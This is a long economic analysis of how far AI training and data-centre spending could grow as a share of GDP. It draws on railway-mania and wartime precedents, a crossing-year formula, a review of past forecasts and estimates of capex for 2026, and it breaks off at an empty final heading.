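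Supporters of the Railway Mania made the same argument from war. They said that if Britain could afford more than £100 million a year to fight Napoleon, it could spend a similar amount on a productive transport network thirty years later, when its economy was larger. They were right that the country could bear the cost, and railway investment never reached half that amount. But a country's ability to pay for a war is no evidence that an investment of the same size will be profitable. The railways earned much less than investors had hoped, and many shareholders lost heavily.

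Aschenbrenner also gets his 3 percent by dividing worldwide AI investment by US GDP, while the railway shares compare one country's investment with its own output. The $1 trillion he predicts for 2027 is less than 1 percent of gross world product, so the prediction is less extreme than his essay made it sound.

The precedents give less support to the later part of the forecast. Aschenbrenner extended the trend to about $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. The 2028 figure would be 6.6 percent of 2025 US GDP, close to the railway peaks, and the 2030 figure would be 26 percent, more than any of the peacetime booms reached. As a share of world output, $8 trillion would be 6.8 percent, a little below the British peak. But Britain was one country investing at that level for one year during the Railway Mania, and the forecast would require it of the entire world.

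### A record is not a limit

A past record is an unreliable ceiling on investment. In Britain, an early railway boom took railway investment to 2.1 percent of GDP in 1838, and within nine years it reached 3.5 times that share.

An investment boom can peak at a low share of GDP before money runs out. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.2 percent of US GDP, though American investors had put several times that share into railroads more than a century before. It probably stopped there because telecoms companies could not find enough profitable networks to build.

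These booms, like the Manhattan Project and Apollo, are famous partly because they were so large. A forecaster estimating how likely a high share of GDP is would also have to count the technologies on which spending stayed low.

Shares of GDP may also be hard to compare across centuries. Taxes took about a tenth of British GDP in the 1840s, while US taxes at all levels of government came to about a third in 2008. Odlyzko therefore scaled British railway investment in 1847 by taxes as well as by GDP. It was equivalent to $1.1 trillion in the US of 2009 when scaled by GDP, and about $3.7 trillion when scaled by taxes. British wealth was also extremely unequal, and low taxes probably left the rich minority with more to invest than a modern population would have at the same level of GDP.

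### How two railway booms ended

In Britain, weak demand stopped new railway projects, and spending then fell as companies finished the lines they had begun. Parliament had to approve each line, because the companies needed the power to force landowners to sell. It approved 805 miles of line in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and a record 4,538 in 1846. By 1850 the figure had dropped to 8.

Odlyzko argues that investors could have foreseen the trouble, because reliable measures showed there would be too little traffic to produce the profits they expected. From 1845 to 1850 the railway network grew from 2,441 to 6,621 miles, but revenue only doubled, from £6.1 million to £12.7 million. Revenue in 1850 was about 5 percent of the capital invested, before the costs of staff, fuel and repairs. Companies also struggled to raise funds for lines already under construction, and share prices fell for years.

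Railway investment continued long after the enthusiasm had faded. In 1850 it was £13.1 million, the same as in 1845 and still 2.5 percent of GDP. According to Odlyzko, shareholders had already spent so much that finishing the lines for a small return seemed better than abandoning them. Investment then settled at about £10 million a year through the 1850s. That averaged 1.5 percent of GDP, so railway investment would have exceeded a one-percent ceiling even after the crash.

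The American railroad boom of the early 1870s ended because lenders stopped funding it. According to the economics website EconoFact, railroads borrowed heavily to build new lines until there were more railroad bonds for sale than investors wanted to buy. Many companies went bankrupt, and their failure brought down one of New York's biggest banks and led to the panic of 1873.

This limit did not last. Fortune counts three separate booms and busts in US railroad construction between 1869 and 1896, so lenders came back twice. Van Nieuwerburgh's average of 2.24 percent covers 1870 to 1890, including the years after the panic. A shortage of finance could interrupt AI spending in the same way without setting a lasting ceiling. But an interruption of several years would matter a great deal for a forecast of when AI will reach some level.

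### Which cases are comparable to AI?

Private investors, most of them individuals, paid for almost all of Britain's railways. Everywhere else, including the US, governments were heavily involved in financing them. So the peacetime boom with the highest share of GDP relied least on public money. Carey assumed that a government could pay ten times as much as a company for one AI experiment. That may be right for a single buyer, but many private investors together can spend far more than a government spends on even its most famous projects.

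Private booms and government projects also end for different reasons. Investors keep spending as long as they expect revenue to cover the cost, and their expectations can change within months. A government can keep funding a project that earns nothing, but it may have no reason to continue once it has built the bomb or reached the moon. Most AI developers depend on the market, so the private booms are the better comparison for the industry. The Manhattan Project and Apollo would be more relevant if a government took over the work.

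Even among private booms, infrastructure owners differed in how much they could earn. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* points out that electric utilities sold power at regulated rates. Factories became much more productive when they switched to electric motors, but utilities charged them only for the electricity they used. Regulation eventually put railroads in a similar position.

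If AI developers could keep a larger share of the value their customers gain than the utilities did, they would have reason to invest more, and the figures for electrification would be too low a guide. They may not be able to, because they charge for much of their output by the amount of text a model processes, much as utilities charge by the kilowatt-hour, and competition, like regulation, can hold down prices.

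AI hardware also has a shorter economic life than railways and canals, which can stay in use for decades, and it can quickly become obsolete, as Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft notes. Britain could cut its railway investment by more than two-thirds after 1847 and still run more trains each year. If chips last four years, an AI industry has to replace a quarter of them every year to maintain its capacity. So there may never be a point when the work is complete and spending can fall. But investors would have to fund the hardware again every few years, and they might tire of this sooner than of paying once for a railway.

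### From a railway network to a training run

The shares in the table are for whole networks, which hundreds of companies and public bodies built over many years. The AI equivalent is all the data centres in a country or the world. A single railway line is more like one large cluster, and a training run is like a few months' use of that line.

The AI industry as a whole could clearly spend more than one percent of GDP. Investment in US railroads averaged more than 2 percent for two decades, and investment in British railways averaged 5.6 percent from 1846 to 1849. These cases make a few percent of GDP a year plausible for AI, at least for some years, and give no sign of a barrier below about 7 percent. Above that level, the only precedents are government programmes, mostly wars. Tunguz puts the New Deal, the US government's response to the Great Depression, at 7.7 percent of GDP in 1936 and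 the First World War at 12.3 percent in 1918. War spending shows how much output a government can redirect in an emergency, but investors who want a return would probably stop at a much lower share.

Single projects have been far smaller. The London and Birmingham Railway, paid for entirely by private investors, cost about £5 million in the 1830s, or about 1 percent of Britain's annual GDP. Construction took five years, so spending averaged about 0.2 percent of GDP a year. The Panama Canal cost the US government $375 million, almost exactly 1 percent of GDP in 1914, the year it opened. The Manhattan Project's total cost was a similar share of a year's GDP, and Apollo's was larger, at up to 3.1 percent.

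If these projects show how much a developer could spend to purchase one cluster, the limit is about 1 percent of US GDP, and the amortised cost of a 100-day run would be at most about 0.07 percent. Aschenbrenner expected a cluster costing $1 trillion or more by about 2030, and thought it might take a national consortium to build. One trillion dollars is 3.3 percent of US GDP in 2025, slightly more than the highest estimate for Apollo. The amortised cost of a 100-day run on a $1 trillion cluster would be about $68 billion, or 0.22 percent of GDP.

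Cotra's threshold allows much more than this. It implies a cluster worth nearly 15 percent of GDP, which would cost more, relative to GDP, than Britain's railway investment in 1846 and 1847 combined. The US did mobilise resources on that scale in the Second World War. At the 1944 rate, its defence spending added up to 15 percent of annual GDP in about five months.

A government could avoid buying all those machines by pooling existing chips, as in the national project that Berg and Ho considered, but the industry's size would still limit the run. If AI spending is steady and only replaces machines as they wear out, using every machine for 100 days costs 100/365, or 27 percent, of a year's spending. For one run to cost 1 percent of GDP, the industry would have to devote all its machines to that run and spend about 3.65 percent of GDP a year, almost exactly the Brookings projection. A developer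 that controlled a fifth of the machines could reach 1 percent only if the industry spent about 18 percent of GDP a year, more than twice the share that British railways took at their peak.

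## When was AI spending expected to reach the ceiling?

Training budgets have grown so much faster than GDP that extrapolating the trend soon takes them to any ceiling. Carey's 2018 figures implied that a single training run would cost one percent of US GDP in 2023 or 2024. Cotra's 2020 assumptions put that point in the early 2040s, and the newest estimate of cost growth puts it in about 2031. These dates come from the same short calculation and differ mainly because the forecasters assumed different growth rates.

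### The crossing-year formula

Suppose the largest training run costs *C* today, and the cost multiplies by *g* every year. GDP is *Y* and grows by a fraction *y* a year (0.05 for 5 percent), and the ceiling is a share *s* of GDP. After *t* years the run costs *C* × *g*^*t* and the ceiling stands at *sY* × (1 + *y*)^*t*. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the wait:

*t* = ln(*sY* / *C*) ÷ (ln *g* − ln(1 + *y*))

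The crossing year is the starting year plus *t*. The first logarithm measures how far the run's cost is below the ceiling, and the part in the second pair of brackets measures how fast the gap closes. If costs grow no faster than GDP, they never reach the ceiling.

Carey's ceiling of $200 billion was 20,000 times the $10 million cost of the largest experiment in 2018, and costs were rising 5.2- to 7.7-fold a year. If GDP stayed constant, as Carey assumed, spending would reach the ceiling in 4.9 years at the faster rate and 6.0 years at the slower one. A private company with a limit of $20 billion would reach it in 3.7 to 4.6 years. Even if specialised chips made computation a thousand times cheaper than the usual trend would, the growth could continue for only another 3.4 to 4.2 years.

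Carey's arithmetic contains a small error. Each tenfold increase in computation took 0.97 years, but Carey used 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year. With the correction, spending would reach the government's limit in 4.5 to 5.5 years, which hardly changes the conclusion.

Cotra's path starts with a $1 billion run in 2025 and doubles every two years, so *g* is 1.41. If GDP in 2025 was about $25 trillion in 2020 dollars and grew 3 percent a year, spending would reach the ceiling after ln(250) ÷ (0.347 − 0.030) = 17.4 years, in 2042. With the 2.5-year doubling time that Hadshar lists, it would do so in 2047. In Cotra's model, it would take longer still, because spending growth slows near the ceiling.

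A present-day calculation could start with a $1 billion training run at the end of 2026. This is more than the highest public estimate, but developers rarely disclose their costs. Nominal US GDP is about $31 trillion, and 5 percent is a reasonable guess for its annual growth. The growth rate of training costs is harder to choose. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* still listed Cottier and colleagues' rate of 2.4-fold a year in September 2025, but Epoch AI's newer estimate is 3.5-fold. At the newer rate, a run would cost one percent of GDP after ln(310) ÷ (1.253 − 0.049) = 4.8 years, in the autumn of 2031. At the older rate, this would take 6.9 years, until late 2033.

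The public record of individual runs suggests slower growth than either. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports a tenfold rise in cost since GPT-4, which amounts to about a doubling every year. The table shows how long the cost of a run would take to grow from $1 billion to different ceilings at each rate.

| Growth in cost per year | 0.1% of GDP | 1% of GDP | 10% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | 5.3 years | 8.9 years | 12.5 years |
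| 2.4 times | 4.2 years | 6.9 years | 9.7 years |
| 3.5 times | 2.9 years | 4.8 years | 6.7 years |

Raising the ceiling tenfold adds only 1.9 years at the newest rate and 2.8 years at the older one. A tenfold error in the starting cost would shift the date by the same amount, because the wait depends on the ratio of the ceiling to that cost. If the largest run at the end of 2026 cost $100 million, for example, spending would reach one percent of GDP 1.9 to 2.8 years later. GDP growth matters even less, since without it the wait at the newest rate would be only about two months shorter.

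The rates of 2.4 and 3.5 probably differ because they are based on different sets of models. Cottier and colleagues fitted their trend to 41 models of all kinds released since late 2015. These included some very expensive early game-playing programs, which make later growth look slower. When they left out models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost they had to estimate, the rate rose to about 2.9. The higher rate also fits the growth in leading developers' total computing spending, which Epoch AI puts at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, although much of that spending pays for answering users.

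The formula gives much earlier dates when applied to those whole budgets. Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. If that spending grew fourfold a year, it would reach one percent of US GDP in early 2028. OpenAI's would reach one percent at about the same time if it grew threefold a year from the $50 billion planned for 2026.

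### The published forecasts

The most dramatic dates come from *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It extended the same OpenAI trend as Carey, a doubling every 3.4 months, and estimated the cost from Google's rental rates for AI chips. At those rates, a petaFLOPS-day (a thousand trillion operations per second for a day) cost about $450. The trend implied that by the end of 2021 a model would take just over a million petaFLOPS-days to train and cost more than $450 million.

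Lohn and Musser projected that the cost of training would pass the whole of US GDP in June 2026 if computing prices stayed flat. If the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled every four years, the date would move to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. The cost would have passed one percent of GDP in 2024.

They also calculated that by October 2024 a training run would cost as much as a year of Apollo. But they put Apollo at 2.2 percent of GDP a year, more than five times its peak-year share in the better-documented figures. With the lower share, the date would be about eight months earlier.

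Lohn and Musser did not expect any of this to happen. They argued that the trend had to break within two or three years, and they thought it might have broken already. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, compared with the 20,000 expected from the trend.

Epoch AI repeated Carey's calculation in 2022 with a slower trend, in which computation doubled every six months. It considered three scenarios for how long this could continue:

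- With slow progress in chips, computation would get ten times cheaper every 12 years, and fast growth would last about 8 more years, until 2030.
- With moderate progress, it would get ten times cheaper every 7 years. Specialised chips would add about 3 years, and growth would last until 2034.
- With fast progress, it would get ten times cheaper every 4 years. Specialised chips would add about 6 years, and growth would last until 2040.

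Epoch AI gave these scenarios weights of 75, 20 and 5 percent, which gives an average wait of a little over nine years. Carey's starting point of $10 million and limit of $200 billion reproduce the results, with waits of 8.3, 9.4 and 12.2 years before adding the extra years for specialised chips.

This calculation treats the growth of computation as fixed, so cheaper chips reduce developers' spending and delay the crossing. If developers instead fix their budgets and use cheaper chips to buy more computation, the crossing year doesn't change. Which assumption is better depends on whether developers plan their runs in FLOP or in dollars.

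In 2023 Epoch AI extrapolated dollar costs directly to estimate when the largest training run would cost more than $233 billion, one percent of US GDP in 2021. The most expensive run in its data was Minerva, a Google model for mathematics from June 2022, at $3.27 million. The cost of a typical notable model had been growing 3.1-fold a year, and at that rate the largest run would pass the threshold in 2032. The cost of the largest models had grown only 1.6-fold a year, which would delay the date to 2047. Epoch AI's best guess was 2040, with a 90 percent interval from 2033 to 2062. For this estimate, it started from $380 million in 2025 and assumed growth of 1.6-fold a year, partly because it expected growth to slow.

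Forecasts from 2024 had costs growing even faster. Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reported that Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, had a median projection of $140 billion for 2030, which he called a naive extrapolation rather than a considered forecast. Lennart Heim, who worked on the governance of computing, warned that the hardware cost of one model could in theory exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s. His warning is consistent with Sevilla's projection, because a cost of $140 billion in 2030 that tripled every year would pass one percent of US GDP in 2031 and all of it in about 2035.

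In *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, a working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Martens (2024) extended the same cost trend to $60 billion per model in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035. Martens started from an estimated cost of $120 million for Gemini Ultra, a Google model from 2023, while Cottier and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4 at $40 million. Seven years of 2.4-fold annual growth from $40 million gives only $18 billion.

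Martens also projected investment by the whole industry. Five large companies would each need $500 billion of infrastructure in 2030, or $2.5 trillion in total, and the total would reach $250 trillion in 2035. Martens put these sums at 7 percent and an impossible 160 percent of world GDP. The 2035 percentage is right, but $2.5 trillion is 7 percent of the world's total investment and only 1.7 percent of the $143 trillion Martens expected for world GDP in 2030. This correction makes the 2030 projection look much less extreme, especially as the industry's capex was already close to $1 trillion a year in 2026.

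The next table gives the year in which one training run would cost one percent of US GDP. Lohn and Musser, Sevilla and Martens did not publish these dates, so the table gives the dates implied by their figures.

| Forecast | Growth in cost per year | Crossing year |
|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | 5.2 to 7.7 times | 2023 or 2024 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 1.4 times | 2042 |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | 8 to 12 times | 2024 |
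| Epoch AI, 2022 | 2.2 to 3.3 times | 2030, 2034 or 2040 |
| Epoch AI, 2023, simple trend | 3.1 times | 2032 |
| Epoch AI, 2023, best guess | 1.6 times | 2040 |
| Sevilla, in Meyer, 2024 | About 3 times | 2031 |
| Martens, 2024 | About 2.5 times | 2032 |

Apart from the two that used OpenAI's trend, most forecasts that extended past growth give dates in the early 2030s. The dates around 2040 come mainly from forecasters who expected growth to slow.

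### Can one machine carry such a run?

A training run also needs a cluster. The $200 billion machine that Pilz and colleagues project for June 2030 would have 2 million chips and cost a little over half a percent of US GDP. If the purchase price grows 1.9-fold a year from the $7 billion cluster of March 2025, it would reach one percent of GDP in 2031.

So far the largest sites have exceeded this projection. During 2026 the largest known data centre was one that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with a capital cost of $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. If two-thirds of that was computing equipment, the hardware cost about $23 billion, compared with the trend's figure of about $16 billion for mid-2026. By November, xAI's Colossus 2 had twice as much computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since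 August 2024, whereas Pilz and colleagues had found a doubling every nine months.

Even so, the trends in run costs and cluster prices do not stay consistent for long. A $1 billion run at the end of 2026 that grew 3.5-fold a year would cost about $80 billion in mid-2030. If clusters lose their value evenly over four years, a 100-day run at that cost would need a cluster worth almost $1.2 trillion, about six times the $200 billion that Pilz and colleagues project. A 100-day run on their cluster would cost about $14 billion, or 0.04 percent of GDP.

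Until now, longer runs have made up some of the difference. Longer runs and rising cluster prices together would make a run about 2.7 times as expensive each year. But developers have to wait for the result of a very long run while better chips and algorithms appear. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that extending a run beyond about nine months isn't worthwhile, and that frontier developers will reach that length around 2027.

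After that, the cost of a run on one site can grow only as fast as the price of the site. If the cost grows 3.5-fold in 2027 and then between 1.9- and 2.2-fold a year, a run would reach one percent of GDP between early 2034 and mid-2035, instead of in 2031. The higher rate assumes that capacity doubles every seven months at recent chip prices. Slower construction would push the date back further. Developers could avoid the single-site limit by spreading a run over several sites, which Pilz and colleagues think they may do anyway to find enough power.

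### Why the earliest dates failed

Carey's dates have passed, as has Lohn and Musser's date for reaching one percent of GDP, and no known training run has cost even $1 billion. The trend that Lohn and Musser extended implied that a model would cost as much as all of US GDP in June 2026. The most expensive known run by then had cost tens of thousands of times less.

The error arose mostly because computation grew more slowly than expected. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing 11.5-fold a year, but computation in frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Chips also improved faster than expected. In Lohn and Musser's middle case, a dollar buys 1.19 times as much computation each year, while Epoch AI's recent figure is 1.49. Dividing the growth in computation by the growth in computation per dollar gives expected budget growth of 9.7-fold a year and actual growth of about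 3.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, slower growth in computation accounts for about four-fifths of the gap, and better chips account for the rest.

Chips may account for even less of the gap. Epoch AI found that price-performance hardly changed from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. With the 1.3-fold improvement Sevilla used in 2024, chips would account for only a tenth of the gap. For Carey, they explain almost nothing, because a rate of 1.49 is within the range Carey considered.

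The error for GPT-4 splits similarly between computation and price. The trend implied a training run of about 19 million petaFLOPS-days in March 2023, at a cost of $8.7 billion. GPT-4 used about 240,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost $40 million to train. The trend was therefore about 80 times too high for computation and less than three times too high for the price per unit. Part of the price error comes from using rental prices, which Cottier and colleagues found produce cost estimates about twice as high as their own method does.

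The slower growth in budgets reflects the slower growth in computation, so it should not be counted as a third error. If developers had raised their budgets 9.7-fold a year, they could have increased computation about 14-fold a year with the available chips. Either they chose not to, or they could not have used the chips. Lohn and Musser thought that managing thousands of processors at once was arguably the main obstacle. Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from 2021, was so large that each copy had to be split across 280 chips, and its developers ran eight copies at the same time.

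Carey's projection also had a misleading starting point, AlphaGo Zero, which was exceptionally expensive for its time. In Epoch AI's 2023 estimates, it cost $1.5 million to train, and no run cost more until Megatron-Turing NLG, at $2.1 million, about four years later. Carey projected that the largest experiment would become hundreds of times more expensive over the same period. Budgets had also been tiny when the boom began, and it is much easier to multiply a budget of a few dollars by ten than a budget of a few billion. On Epoch AI's trend line, a typical notable model cost two cents to train in 2009 and $80,000 in 2022.

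Some forecasters overcorrected for this. In 2022 Epoch AI projected that the largest model of 2025 would use about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at most 1.4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ by Epoch AI's estimate. The 2023 best guess that costs would grow 1.6-fold a year also looks too low, because even the highest publicly known cost of a single training run has doubled every year since GPT-4.

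### What a missed date says about the ceiling

The early dates were badly wrong as predictions of spending, but the argument that the trend could not last was right. Lohn and Musser, like Carey, said that growth would have to slow before spending reached an absurd level. Growth did slow, but not because spending was near the ceiling. When AlphaGo Zero's record fell in 2021, the new record-holder still cost less than 1/100,000 of one percent of US GDP, and Google and Microsoft had enough cash to pay for a far larger run.

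The missed dates therefore show that the assumed growth rates were wrong, but they don't test the ceiling. The formula would also have given the wrong year with a ceiling of 0.1 percent or 10 percent of GDP. At Carey's growth rates, spending would reach those two ceilings only two to three years apart, so the missed dates can't show which ceiling is right. Evidence for a ceiling would have to come from spending that approached some share of GDP and then stopped rising even though investors still had good reasons to want more.

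The early slowdown supports Hadshar's view that a maximum is a poor guess for where spending will settle, because spending can stop following a trend long before developers run out of money. But a pause doesn't necessarily mean that spending has reached its ceiling. A forecaster who assumed it had in the four years after AlphaGo Zero would have put the ceiling at about $2 million, and the record has since risen more than a hundredfold.

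## Has AI spending already passed one percent of GDP?

Industry-wide AI spending has passed one percent of US GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, the AI boom had added investment in the US worth about 1.3 percent of the country's GDP, and the largest cloud companies' worldwide capex was about 3 percent of US GDP. That capex was still less than one percent of gross world product. Cotra's threshold applies to the cost of a single training run, which would have had to be hundreds of times higher to reach it.

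US GDP had grown to about $33 trillion a year by then, so one percent was about $330 billion.

### What the industry spends

*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) puts US AI investment at about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, using an Epoch AI measure that leaves out most ordinary computer spending. Computing infrastructure as a whole, including the computers businesses would have bought anyway, was about 1.5 percent of GDP, up from an average of 0.7 percent between 2015 and 2022. Another Epoch AI page puts the 2026 figure at 1.4 percent.

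In *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (2026), the economics writer Matthew Klein uses a broader category that covers computers, telecoms equipment and data centre shells (the buildings without their contents). He reports that US businesses spent 2.5 percent of GDP on these in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3 percent from 2009 to 2024. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman puts the same kinds of spending at 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year.

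The official figures for communications equipment combine data centre switches with telephone and office networks that have nothing to do with AI, so Epoch AI doesn't use them. It estimates the data centre part from the sales of Nvidia and the network switch maker Arista.

Passing one percent also means little for Klein's measure, because US businesses were already spending more than that before the boom. The increase is more informative, and the latest figure exceeds Klein's earlier average by 1.2 percent of GDP. Furman, who compares spending with its trend from 2015 to 2022, gets 1.3 percent for the third quarter and expects 1.6 percent by the end of the year. Juniewicz's 0.8 percent is for two quarters earlier, and spending is rising so fast that this could account for most of the difference. Together, the estimates suggest that AI investment inside the US passed one percent of GDP in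 about the second quarter of 2026.

Company accounts give larger totals, mainly because they include data centres in other countries. The combined capex of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet rose from $97 billion in 2020 (less than half a percent of US GDP) to more than $400 billion in 2025 (about 1.3 percent). Van Nieuwerburgh reports projections of more than $800 billion for 2026 (about 2.4 percent). The market research firm TrendForce expects these five companies plus Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance to spend $957 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

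| Source | Period | What the figure counts | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniewicz | First quarter of 2026 | US data centres, networking and above-trend computers | 0.8% |
| Furman | Third quarter of 2026 | Above-trend US spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment | 1.3% |
| Juniewicz | First quarter of 2026 | All US computing infrastructure | 1.5% |
| Klein | Third quarter of 2026 | All US spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre shells | 2.5% |
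| Van Nieuwerburgh | 2026, projected | Worldwide capex of five US companies | More than 2.4% |
| TrendForce, in Telecompaper | 2026, projected | Worldwide capex of five US and four Chinese companies | 2.9% |
| Klein | Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | Worldwide capex of six US companies, including SpaceX | 3.0% |

Estimates that include software are even higher. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* puts US investment in data centres, computers and software at more than $1 trillion a year, or about 3.5 percent of GDP. But software makes up about three-quarters of that total, and Klein finds that software investment has kept growing at its pre-ChatGPT pace, so most of it would probably have happened without the AI boom.

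Klein's company total suggests a larger increase in US investment than Furman's above-trend figure of 1.3 percent of GDP, or about $430 billion. The six companies in Klein's total were spending at a rate of $1 trillion a year in the third quarter, seven times as much as when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Their yearly capex has risen by roughly $860 billion. If 70 percent of this increase was in the US, the share that Epoch AI assumes for networking equipment, their extra US investment was about $600 billion, or 1.8 percent of GDP.

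Part of the gap may be real. Capex also pays for land, power equipment and, in Amazon's case, warehouses, while other businesses may be buying fewer machines because they rent from the cloud companies. The 70 percent share could also be too high. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a paper by Bank of Italy economists, puts roughly half of the world's data centre capacity in the US. Using half instead of 70 percent gives $430 billion, the same as Furman's figure. The world total includes Chinese companies' data centres, so half is probably too low for American companies, but spending is above one percent of GDP with either share.

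Higher prices account for some of the increase. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips and other components. A rising share of GDP therefore overstates how much faster the stock of computing equipment is growing.

### Why the same spending is below one percent of world output

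TrendForce's $957 billion is about 2.9 percent of US GDP but only 0.8 percent of the world's $118 trillion GDP in 2025. It is less than half a percent of world GDP measured at purchasing power parity.

The nine companies' capex will probably pass one percent of world output at market exchange rates in 2027. If world output grows about 4 percent a year, it will be close to $128 trillion that year, and TrendForce forecasts capex of more than $1.5 trillion, or about 1.2 percent of output. Capex would have to grow by only about a third in 2027 to reach one percent, and TrendForce expects it to grow by 60 percent, up from 50 percent in its earlier forecast.

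### Why so much spending has added so little to GDP

AI spending equal to one percent of GDP contributes less than one percent to GDP, because buying imported equipment leaves GDP unchanged, and most of the equipment in American data centres comes from other countries. American companies such as Nvidia design most of the chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them, and plants in Asia and Mexico assemble many of the servers.

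Furman assumes that imports supply about 90 percent of the computers, 80 percent of the communications equipment and 10 percent of the construction. Equipment makes up most of the above-trend spending, so the average is 75 percent. The first step is then simple arithmetic:

1.3 percent of GDP × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.3 percent of GDP

Furman ran the extra investment through the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy, which also includes knock-on effects. People who earn money from building data centres spend some of it, which raises GDP further. But the economy was already near full employment, so in the model the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, which reduces spending on things like housing. These effects roughly cancel out in the model. By the third quarter of 2026, GDP was about 0.3 percent higher than without the buildout, and unemployment was 0.1 percentage point lower.

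The rise in share prices had about as large an effect on GDP as the buildout itself, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. With this extra spending included, the boom had raised GDP by about 0.6 percent. Furman leaves out any productivity gains from AI, which Carollo and colleagues also found to be small so far.

These estimates could be too low. Furman warns in *What If?*, a page of similar simulations, that the Federal Reserve's model tends to produce small responses, partly because its equations rely on data from calmer periods. But trade data suggest that the import share may be even higher than 75 percent, which would make the effect smaller.

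Three other Federal Reserve economists estimate that AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage point to the economy's 2.1 percent annual growth rate in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Net imports of computers and parts alone reduced the contribution by 0.45 point. Because 0.73 point is an annual rate, it means that AI spending raised GDP by just under 0.2 percent by the end of the quarter. That is a lot for one quarter if the whole boom had added only 0.3 percent by the autumn. But their estimate also includes software and power infrastructure, much of which comes from American producers, and it does not subtract the housing and other investment that higher interest rates discouraged.

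Imports matter less in the long run. Once a data centre is running, the services it sells count as US output even if all its chips came from Taiwan. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that, at early 2026 prices and usage rates, services from new AI data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment in them did.

A spending ceiling should be compared with the full amount spent, because the buyer has to pay for an imported server just as it would for one made in Texas. The 0.3 percent that the buildout added to GDP is therefore the wrong figure to compare with a one-percent ceiling. Imports do reduce the strain on the American economy, because factories and workers abroad produce most of the equipment and the US doesn't have to move a full 1.3 percent of its own labour and capital into the industry.

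Other kinds of investment have nevertheless declined. Private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023 and 2024 to 16.1 percent, according to Furman. Over the past year, spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13 percent after adjusting for costs, and spending on factories fell by 22 percent. Higher interest rates probably explain some of this, so AI is unlikely to be the only cause.

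### What one training run costs

The most expensive run with a public estimate cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's $40 million. A calculation from computing power gives a similar answer. xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4. With the price-performance that Berg and Ho used, each dollar of hardware provides 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. If the hardware runs at 40 percent of its maximum speed over a four-year life, or 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, a dollar buys

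2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 0.4 × 1.26 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Grok 4 would then have cost about $450 million, before electricity, so $500 million is a reasonable round figure for the largest known runs. That is 0.0015 percent of US GDP and would have to grow about 660-fold to reach one percent.

Training runs will probably soon cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, if they don't already. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 3.5-fold a year, the cost of a run would rise from $500 million to about $6 billion in two years. The threshold would still be 33 times the cost of a $10 billion run.

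Someone could have trained a much more expensive model in secret, but the number of chips a developer has limits how much it could have spent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, based on the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres. Google DeepMind probably had slightly less, though Epoch AI thinks it could have had as many as 2.5 million. At about $35,000 a chip, the average for xAI's Colossus, 2.5 million chips would cost $88 billion. No developer would use all its chips for one training run, because it would have none left for customers or other research. Even if one did so for 100 days, the run would cost only about $6 billion, or a fiftieth of one percent of GDP, assuming the chips lose their value evenly over four years.

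Yearly budgets give a looser limit for 2026. Anthropic published its accounts in October, when it filed to go public. Its computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Even if all of that had gone to one training run, the run would have cost only 1/37 of the threshold.

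| | Cost | Share of US GDP | Growth needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known final training run | About $500 million | 0.0015% | 660-fold |
| All of Anthropic's computing, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | 0.027% | 37-fold |
| Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana | $35 billion | 0.11% | 9-fold |
| All of OpenAI's computing, 2026 | $50 billion | 0.15% | 7-fold |

The price of the largest cluster and one developer's whole computing budget are also below one percent of GDP, but they are much closer to it than the cost of a single training run is.

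### How developers divide their computing

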